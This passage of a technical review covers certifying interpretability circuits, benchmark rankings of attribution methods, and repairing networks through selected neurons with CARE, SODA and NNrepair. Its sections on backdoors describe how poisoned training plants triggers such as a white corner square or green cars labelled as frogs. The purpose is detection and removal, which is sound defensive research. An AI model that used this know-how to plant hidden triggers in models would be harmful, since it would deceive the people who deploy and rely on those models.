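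Asiaee tested GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about Mary and John, copying the activations of a circuit's attention heads from a run on the normal prompt into a run on a corrupted prompt. The score is the share of the lost logit difference that this restores, limited to between 0 and 1. A circuit of 13 heads restored 97.2% on average. The betting method needed 102 samples to certify an average score of at least 0.90 and 357 to certify at least 0.95. The simple sequence needed 1,875 samples to certify 0.90 and couldn't certify 0.95 with 2,000.

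However, a circuit of only three heads restored 96.4% and was certified at 0.90 after 110 samples. The test shows that either circuit is nearly sufficient under this kind of patch, but not whether the other ten heads matter when the model runs normally. Capping the score at 1 also hides circuits that exaggerate the behaviour. The guarantee covers only the average score, so a circuit with a mean of 0.95 could still fail completely on one prompt in twenty.

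Another experiment shows how much the choice of interventions matters. Asiaee simplified an MNIST network by keeping 256 of the 512 neurons in its second hidden layer, then swapped activations between two images in both the original and the simplified network to check whether the two networks' predictions agreed. When each retained neuron was swapped with probability 0.1, the best method of choosing neurons gave 99.0% agreement, certified at 0.90 after 64 samples. When the probability was 0.5, agreement fell to 68.9%, and no simplified network could be certified at 0.90.

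A set of 256 randomly chosen neurons also passed the milder test, with 95.4% agreement. A high certified score is therefore weak evidence for a particular set of neurons unless random sets of the same size score clearly lower.

Analysts often want to concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail. Asiaee allows this by mixing such interventions with the original distribution and weighting the scores to correct for the change. In the tests, this method needed more samples than ordinary sampling. It took a median of 118 samples, rather than 88, to show that a poor simplification was below 0.70, and 3,800, rather than 1,217, to certify a good one at 0.90.

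An analyst who tests many circuits and reports the best one needs a stricter threshold for each test, such as the permitted error probability divided by the number of circuits tested. No statistical correction can establish whether the chosen score measures the right thing.

### How attribution methods rank

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare methods on the same models, tasks and replacement values. Each method has to supply circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections upwards. The benchmark measures the faithfulness of each and summarises the resulting curve in two ways:

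- The *circuit performance ratio* (CPR) is the area under the curve, so higher is better. This is the score on which Matryoshka attribution now leads, and it rewards exaggeration.
- The *circuit-model distance* (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so lower is better. It penalises circuits that fall short and those that exaggerate.

CMD is the better measure for someone who wants to know what the network does. On this measure, a version of integrated gradients that follows the path between two inputs did best on average across all models, narrowly ahead of attribution patching. The order is slightly different for Llama-3.1 alone, for which Arora, Wu and colleagues averaged the scores over five sets of questions:

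| Method | Average CMD |
|---|---|
| RelP, connections | 0.08 |
| Attribution patching, connections | 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients along the input path, connections | 0.10 |
| Integrated gradients along the activations, connections | 0.16 |
| Integrated gradients, whole components | 0.41 |
| Attribution patching, whole components | 0.45 |
| Information flow routes (no interventions) | 0.59 |
| Random connections | 0.74 |

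Arora, Wu and colleagues used RelP to find their 200 neurons. RelP freezes the nonlinear parts of the model at their values on the current input, then computes gradients in a single backward pass.

Whole components score poorly partly because the benchmark counts each one as being as large as all its outgoing connections combined. Most of these components are attention heads and MLP blocks, so the ranking may not hold for single neurons.

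Exact patching of one connection at a time was nearly perfect for GPT-2 on the Mary and John task (0.02, where 0 is perfect) but poor for Qwen-2.5 (0.49). Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. They could run exact patching only on fewer examples, and the effects of patching connections separately may not predict the effect of patching them together. In a model trained to contain a known circuit, exact patching ranked the true connections worse than chance, scoring 0.28 where guessing gives about 0.5. The best method scored 0.81.

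Later entries improved on these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that averaging the scores of several methods gave the best CPR among the entries. For GPT-2 on the Mary and John task, averaging reached a CPR of 2.43, compared with 1.85 for integrated gradients. Another team discarded connections whose effect changed sign between samples of the training data. This gave low distances on most tasks, but a distance of 0.45 for Llama-3.1 on multiple-choice questions.

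These rankings need careful reading. The averaging method also has a CMD of 0.03 for the same model and task, but it must have used different circuits for that score. Circuits with an average faithfulness of 2.43 would have a CMD of at least 1.43, because CMD measures how far faithfulness is from 1. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), changing the ablation method can also reverse the ranking of discovery methods.

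### Judging a published claim

A reader can apply these checks in order, since a claim that fails an early one may not be worth testing further:

1. **Identify the claim.** Look for the exact neurons, outcome, inputs and replacement values. If any of these is missing, nobody can repeat the test.
2. **Look for new data.** The researchers should have tested the neurons on inputs that they didn't use to select them.
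3. **Check sufficiency.** With everything else replaced, the outcome should be close to the full network's on individual inputs as well as on average. A circuit that exaggerates the behaviour also fails.
4. **Check necessity.** Removing the whole group should remove the behaviour. Removing its members one at a time is not a substitute.
5. **Compare with random groups.** Groups of the same size from the same layers should do clearly worse on both tests.
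6. **Look for superfluous neurons.** The researchers should have tried to remove single neurons and at least some pairs, and should say which grade of minimality they claim.
7. **Change the conditions.** The result should survive a second replacement value, inputs of a different kind, and a deliberate search for counterexamples. For a small network, ask for a proof and check that its region is wide enough to matter.
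8. **Check the uncertainty.** Look for an interval, a stopping rule that the interval allows for, and the number of candidates that the researchers tried before reporting this one.
9. **Compare the conclusion with the test.** Passing all these checks shows that the neurons control the outcome under the stated conditions. It doesn't show what they represent, or that no other group would pass.

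## Repairing a network through the neurons found responsible

Sun and colleagues scored hidden neurons to repair networks, and their repairs also test the scores. If a few neurons are responsible for a fault, adjusting those neurons' weights should remove it without disturbing much else. Their method, CARE, changes only the weights of the top-ranked 10% of neurons and does not add or remove any.

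### From a ranking to new weights

CARE finds the new weights by particle swarm optimisation, a search method modelled on flocks of birds and schools of fish. Each of the 20 particles is a complete list of candidate weights for the chosen neurons. At every step, a particle moves towards the best weights it has tried so far and the best that any particle has tried:

velocity ← 0.8 × velocity + r1 × (own best − position) + r2 × (swarm's best − position)

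position ← position + velocity

Here r1 and r2 are random numbers between 0 and 0.41. (Sun and colleagues describe all the particles as starting at the original weights with zero velocity. Under these equations such a swarm would never move, so their program must vary the start in some way.)

The best weights are those with the lowest value of

(1 − α) × fault + α × (1 − accuracy)

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much accuracy matters. For a backdoor, the fault is the share of triggered inputs that the network assigns to the attacker's class. For unfairness, it is the share of sampled people whose decision changes when only their protected feature changes. The search ends when the network meets the requirement, when ten steps in a row bring no improvement, or after 100 steps.

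In the income example, the rates of favourable predictions for men and women were allowed to differ by at most 1 percentage point. The original difference was 1.30 points. CARE selected 13 of the 139 neurons, and with α at 0.8 the search stopped after 17 steps. The difference fell to 0.70 points, and accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.86.

For every 1,000 people, the repair narrows the gap between the groups by 6 favourable predictions but adds about 20 mistakes, which looks like a poor trade-off. However, the search was minimising a weighted combination of lost accuracy and unfairness, measured as the share of people whose decision depended on gender. With α at 0.8, one point of accuracy counts as much as four points of unfairness. If the search measured accuracy on similar data, the new weights would have scored better only if that share had fallen by about eight points. Gender was probably helping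 some people and hurting others of the same sex, and these effects mostly cancelled out in the group figure.

### Results for three kinds of fault

The fairness tests covered three networks and six combinations of network and protected feature:

| Network and feature | Unfairness before | Unfairness after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, race | 4.31% | 1.19% | 0.88 | 0.85 |
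| Income, age | 3.31% | 2.30% | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Income, gender | 1.30% | 0.70% | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Credit, age | 6.59% | 0.05% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Credit, gender | 5.24% | 3.74% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bank marketing, age | 5.44% | 0.28% | 0.92 | 0.91 |

Sun and colleagues call all of these repairs successful, but three of the six still break the 1% limit. All six meet a 5% limit, which they consider more realistic, though the income network already met it before the repair. The credit network's perfect accuracy suggests that they measured it on training data, so the lack of any accuracy loss there is weak evidence.

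The backdoor experiments with CARE used three image classifiers trained to assign any picture with a small white square in the corner to a class of the attacker's choice. CARE cut the attack's success rate from over 98% to under 1% and changed accuracy by less than a percentage point. The experiments assumed that the defender doesn't know the trigger, so both success rates were measured with an approximate trigger reconstructed from the network. A test with the original white square would have been more convincing.

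The backdoor repairs also covered only the dense layers, in which every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer. Sun and colleagues left out the convolutional layers because these tend to extract local features such as edges. That may be sensible, but it means they located the fault partly by assuming in advance where to look.

The safety tests used three of the collision-avoidance networks. On 10,000 inputs for which the original network broke a safety property, the repaired networks broke it 0.65%, 0% and 0.01% of the time. None broke it on 10,000 other inputs that the original had handled correctly. Because these rates come from samples, they don't prove that the property always holds. Even with no failures in 10,000 random inputs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.03% at 95% confidence.

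### Does the choice of neurons matter?

To find out whether the causal scores helped, Sun and colleagues repeated the repairs with neurons chosen by gradient, with randomly chosen neurons, and with every weight in the network. These are the averages of their results for each network (a few averages in the paper's text differ):

| Weights searched | Unfairness removed | Accuracy lost in fairness repairs | Backdoor success removed | Safety violations removed |
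|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest causal scores | 62% | 1.5 points | 99% | 99.8% |
| Chosen by gradient | 74% | 17.8 points | 27% | 36% |
| Chosen at random | 74% | 11.8 points | 6% | 24% |
| All weights | 68% | 20.1 points | 36% | 74% |

For backdoors and safety, the causal scores led to much better repairs than the alternatives, with almost no loss of accuracy. These results are the best evidence for CARE's ranking.

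The fairness results are harder to interpret. Random selection removed more unfairness than CARE in four of the six tests, but it usually reduced accuracy far more. On the income network, it removed 74% to nearly 100% of the unfairness and left the network 74% to 78% accurate. About 76% of the people in the data set earn $50,000 or less, so a network that predicted this for everyone would be perfectly fair and about 76% accurate. The random repairs may have made the network predict this for nearly everyone.

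CARE's score can rank neurons that carry gender information near the bottom, so its smaller changes don't necessarily mean that it found the neurons responsible for the bias. Adjusting neurons that had little influence on the output would also remove less unfairness and do less damage, which is the pattern on the income network. That explanation doesn't fit the credit network, where CARE removed 99% of the age unfairness and random selection removed 43%.

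The comparison also favours CARE in three ways. First, Sun and colleagues chose α for each network after looking at how CARE performed, then used the same values for the other methods. A larger α might have made the random repairs less fair and more accurate. Second, the gradient method measured each neuron's effect on the favourable output, while CARE's fairness score measured unfairness itself, so the two differed in what they measured as well as how. Third, the search over all weights had no more time than CARE's and never converged. Given enough time, it should do at least as well, because it can make every repair that CARE can.

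### What a successful repair proves

Changing a neuron's weights can remove a fault that the neuron played no part in, because the neuron may carry information that is useful for the repair. A successful repair therefore doesn't show that the changed neurons caused the fault.

We can see this by cutting the connection from h2 to h3 in the small network. The output still equals x1 on the four binary inputs, and h2 now has no effect on it whatever value we force. Suppose that the output for (1, 0) ought to be 0. If we reconnect h2 with a weight of +1, the equation for h3 becomes

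h3 = ReLU(1 − h1 + h2)

On the input (1, 0), h1 and h2 are both 1, so h3 is 1 and y is 0, as required. On the other three inputs, h2 is 0 and nothing changes. The network is now correct on all four inputs. The repair works because h2, which previously had no effect on the output, is active only on the input that needed correcting.

Comparing the top-ranked neurons with random ones therefore gives better evidence than the repair alone. A more informative experiment would repair the network through many groups of neurons, with high, medium and low scores, and check whether the score predicts how well the repair works. Researchers have run a similar experiment on facts in language models.

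### Locating and editing facts in language models

In 2022, Meng and co-authors used causal tracing to decide which layers to change when editing facts in a language model. Tracing adds random noise to the representation of a fact's subject, restores the original activations at one place in the network, and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns. For example, GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" at a probability of 0.923. Adding noise to "The Space Needle" lowers the probability to 0.001. If restoring the activations at one place brings back most of the lost probability, that place seems to carry the fact.

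In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the layers with the largest tracing effects are the best ones to edit. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, then used Meng's editing method, ROME, to replace each fact with a false one at each of several layers. At ROME's default layer, edits worked slightly worse for facts with larger tracing effects (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

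This result is partly a ceiling effect. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain. But the conclusion also held for other measures of success, another model, and methods whose success varied more. Across four editing methods and five versions of the task, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variance.

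Hase and colleagues suggest that a transformer builds up information over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what others contribute. In their view, tracing still shows where information travels during a normal run, but where to intervene is a different question. Their experiments concern whole layers and simple facts, so they don't rule out a closer link between tracing results and the best place to edit for neurons or for other kinds of fault.

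*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) shows how a weak editing method can make a location look special. Earlier researchers had used probes to pick, from a model's 1,024 attention heads, 16 that seemed to represent truthfulness. They then made the model's answers more truthful by adding a fixed vector to the output of each of these heads. When Wang and Veitch applied this edit to 16 random heads, it usually had no noticeable effect.

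They then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. The random sets now worked about as well as the chosen ones, and both came close to fine-tuning every layer's attention output weights. Editing a single head matched the fine-tuned model for 5 of 24 heads picked at random, and none of those 5 had scored well on the probes.

The original heads came from probes, so this isn't a direct test of causal scores. But it raises a doubt about CARE's comparison, because a better search than particle swarm might also have found good repairs among random neurons. Even then, the scores would still be useful for finding where a search that uses little compute will succeed.

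Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, reply that localisation helps if it identifies the right stage of the computation. In their account, a language model first looks up facts about a subject in some of its MLP layers, and later components extract the requested fact and turn it into an answer. Methods that measure only the effect on the output tend to pick the later components. Editing those components can stop the model from giving a fact when asked in one way, but leave the fact in the network.

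They changed the sport associated with 16 or 64 athletes in three models, fine-tuning only the chosen components and keeping the number of trainable weights the same for most methods. They compared the edits in two ways:

- **A new question format.** After training on sentences to complete, the researchers asked multiple-choice questions. Editing the lookup layers produced the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than the other methods did.
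- **Retraining.** They retrained the edited models on the original sports of half the athletes and tested the other half. This recovered as much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten facts after edits guided by causal tracing, and about 20% after edits to the lookup layers.

This qualifies the result of Hase and colleagues more than it contradicts it. Guo and colleagues also found that editing the locations chosen by output-based methods was often no better than updating the whole model. For the sports facts, they found the lookup layers by training probes and choosing the layers where the probes' accuracy rose sharply, so the success came from a hypothesis about what each stage does rather than from a better causal score. When the task was changing every athlete in one sport, most choices of location worked about equally well.

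Their tests would also suit other repairs. For example, one could fine-tune a classifier repaired with CARE on a few triggered images and see whether the backdoor returns for other triggered images.

### Backdoors without an added trigger

A *semantic backdoor* uses a natural feature as its trigger. An attacker might label the green cars in the training data as frogs, without altering any picture. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Semantic Backdoor Detection and Mitigation*, adapted the approach behind CARE to this problem. Their method, SODA, scores a neuron h for each class c as

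| E[yc] − E[yc | do(h = h + 1)] |

where yc is the network's score for class c, and the outer bars mean the size of the difference. Unlike CARE's score, this one has a baseline. It also raises each neuron above its current value, because the defender has only clean images and the neurons that respond to the trigger may be off on all of them.

SODA applies this causal analysis to the last dense layer. If each class score is a weighted sum of the neurons in that layer, adding 1 to a neuron changes the score by the connecting weight, whatever the image. In that case, the analysis amounts to reading off the sizes of the weights.

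The rest of the method has three steps:

1. Correlate each class's pattern of neuron scores with the average pattern for the other classes. An unusually low correlation marks the attacker's target class. In a network that labelled 8s on a blue background as 3s, the correlation was 0.45 for class 3 and between 0.60 and 0.74 for the rest.
2. Find the class whose clean images give the target class an unusually high score, which here was the 8s. Then alter some of these images by gradient steps until the network assigns them to the target class, as substitutes for the unknown triggered images.
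3. Fine-tune only the weights on paths through the neurons that stand out for the target class, using the altered images with their correct labels and a small set of clean ones.

SODA identified the right pair of classes in all 14 infected networks and raised no false alarms on 7 clean ones. The repairs reduced the attacks' average success rate from 97.2% to 0 and lowered accuracy by about two points. A version that scored neurons by removing them identified only 3 of the 14 backdoors correctly. Like zero ablation, it misses neurons that are off on the clean images.

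The repair results don't show how much of the benefit comes from choosing particular neurons. A rival method that retrains the whole last layer brought the attack's success rate below 15% in only four networks, but it didn't use SODA's altered images, which may account for much of the difference. The choice of layer also matters. In two infected networks, analysing a layer near the output identified both backdoors, while analysing a middle layer identified one and analysing a layer near the input identified neither. The analysis near the input took nearly ten hours, compared with less than a minute for the last layer.

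### Solving for the new weights

Usman, Gopinath and colleagues (2021), in *NNrepair*, locate suspicious neurons without forcing any values. They learn which neurons in a layer are usually on or off when the network correctly recognises a class. If a misclassified input breaks this pattern, they suspect the neurons that differ. They then look for connections into those neurons that carry larger values on failing inputs than on passing ones, and use a constraint solver to find small changes to their weights that restore the pattern.

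In their example, correct inputs of class 0 turn a neuron off, but the input (1.5, 2) turns it on and the network chooses class 1. The neuron's sum on this input is

5 + (−1.5 + δ) × 2.75

where δ is the change to one weight. With no change the sum is 0.875. It falls to 0 or below if δ is at most about −0.32, and the solution δ = −0.4 turns the neuron off and corrects the answer. The solver also requires the neuron to stay off for the other class 0 inputs. Its guarantee covers only the inputs in the constraints. When the repair is to an inner layer, the guarantee concerns only the pattern, which usually but not always leads to the right class.

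On a digit classifier with a backdoor, the original network correctly classified 10.38% of triggered images. Repairing an inner layer raised this accuracy by 1.81 percentage points. Repairing the last layer, where the constraints refer directly to the right answer, raised it by 45.56 points but lowered accuracy on clean images by 3.11 points. Editing the last layer worked better, but this doesn't show that the backdoor was there. In tests by Sun and colleagues on two classifiers, CARE reduced the success of backdoor attacks by 99.9%, and NNrepair reduced it by 19.3%.

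### From single neurons to paths

In *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee (2023) argue that ranking neurons separately misses faults that spread from layer to layer. For each input, they pass the output score backwards through the network and note the neurons in each layer that receive the largest shares. They link these neurons into paths, then use formulas from software debugging to rank the paths by how often they appear in failing and passing runs.

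They test the ranking by generating new inputs that activate a suspicious path and counting how many expose faults, but they don't repair the network. Their best version reached a fault detection rate of 96.75%, compared with 89.90% for DeepFault, which ranks single neurons. But this version also used a new way of generating inputs, which activates the neurons of a path one after another. With ordinary gradient steps, path analysis reached only 60.61%, so the improvement over DeepFault depends on the new way of generating inputs.

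### Causal repair since CARE

Vares and Johnson's 2025 review describes CCBR, a successor to CARE that Liu and co-authors published in 2024. CCBR uses counterfactuals to trace faulty neurons and replaces CARE's particle swarm with an algorithm that balances several goals. Such an algorithm can offer a range of trade-offs between accuracy and removing a fault, so the analyst doesn't have to fix α in advance. The limitations listed in the review include reduced accuracy in some cases and doubts about whether CCBR works on larger models.

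The review also notes that causal repair has no standard benchmark, and it doesn't compare the methods' results. The tests of CARE and NNrepair show that conclusions can depend on the network, which layers can be repaired and how long each search may run. A useful benchmark would keep all three the same across methods and include randomly chosen neurons as a control.

Most recent work on repairing language models through their components belongs to mechanistic interpretability. The April 2026 version of the survey by Zhang and colleagues covers more than 200 papers and separates methods that locate a component from methods that change it. The changes include scaling activations, fine-tuning selected weights and adding vectors to activations. By this classification, CARE combines causal attribution with fine-tuning selected weights.

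In a language model's MLP block, the analyst can also choose which of a neuron's weights to change, a choice that CARE's search leaves implicit. One set of weights determines when the neuron is active, and another determines what it adds to the running total. Halving the second set has the same effect as halving the activation on every input, so if scaling the activation corrects the fault in an experiment, the same scaling can be made permanent in the weights without any search. Changing the first set can instead stop the neuron from responding to the inputs the model gets wrong while it still responds to others. This is better when the neuron is useful on those other inputs, provided that the signals reaching it differ between the two groups.
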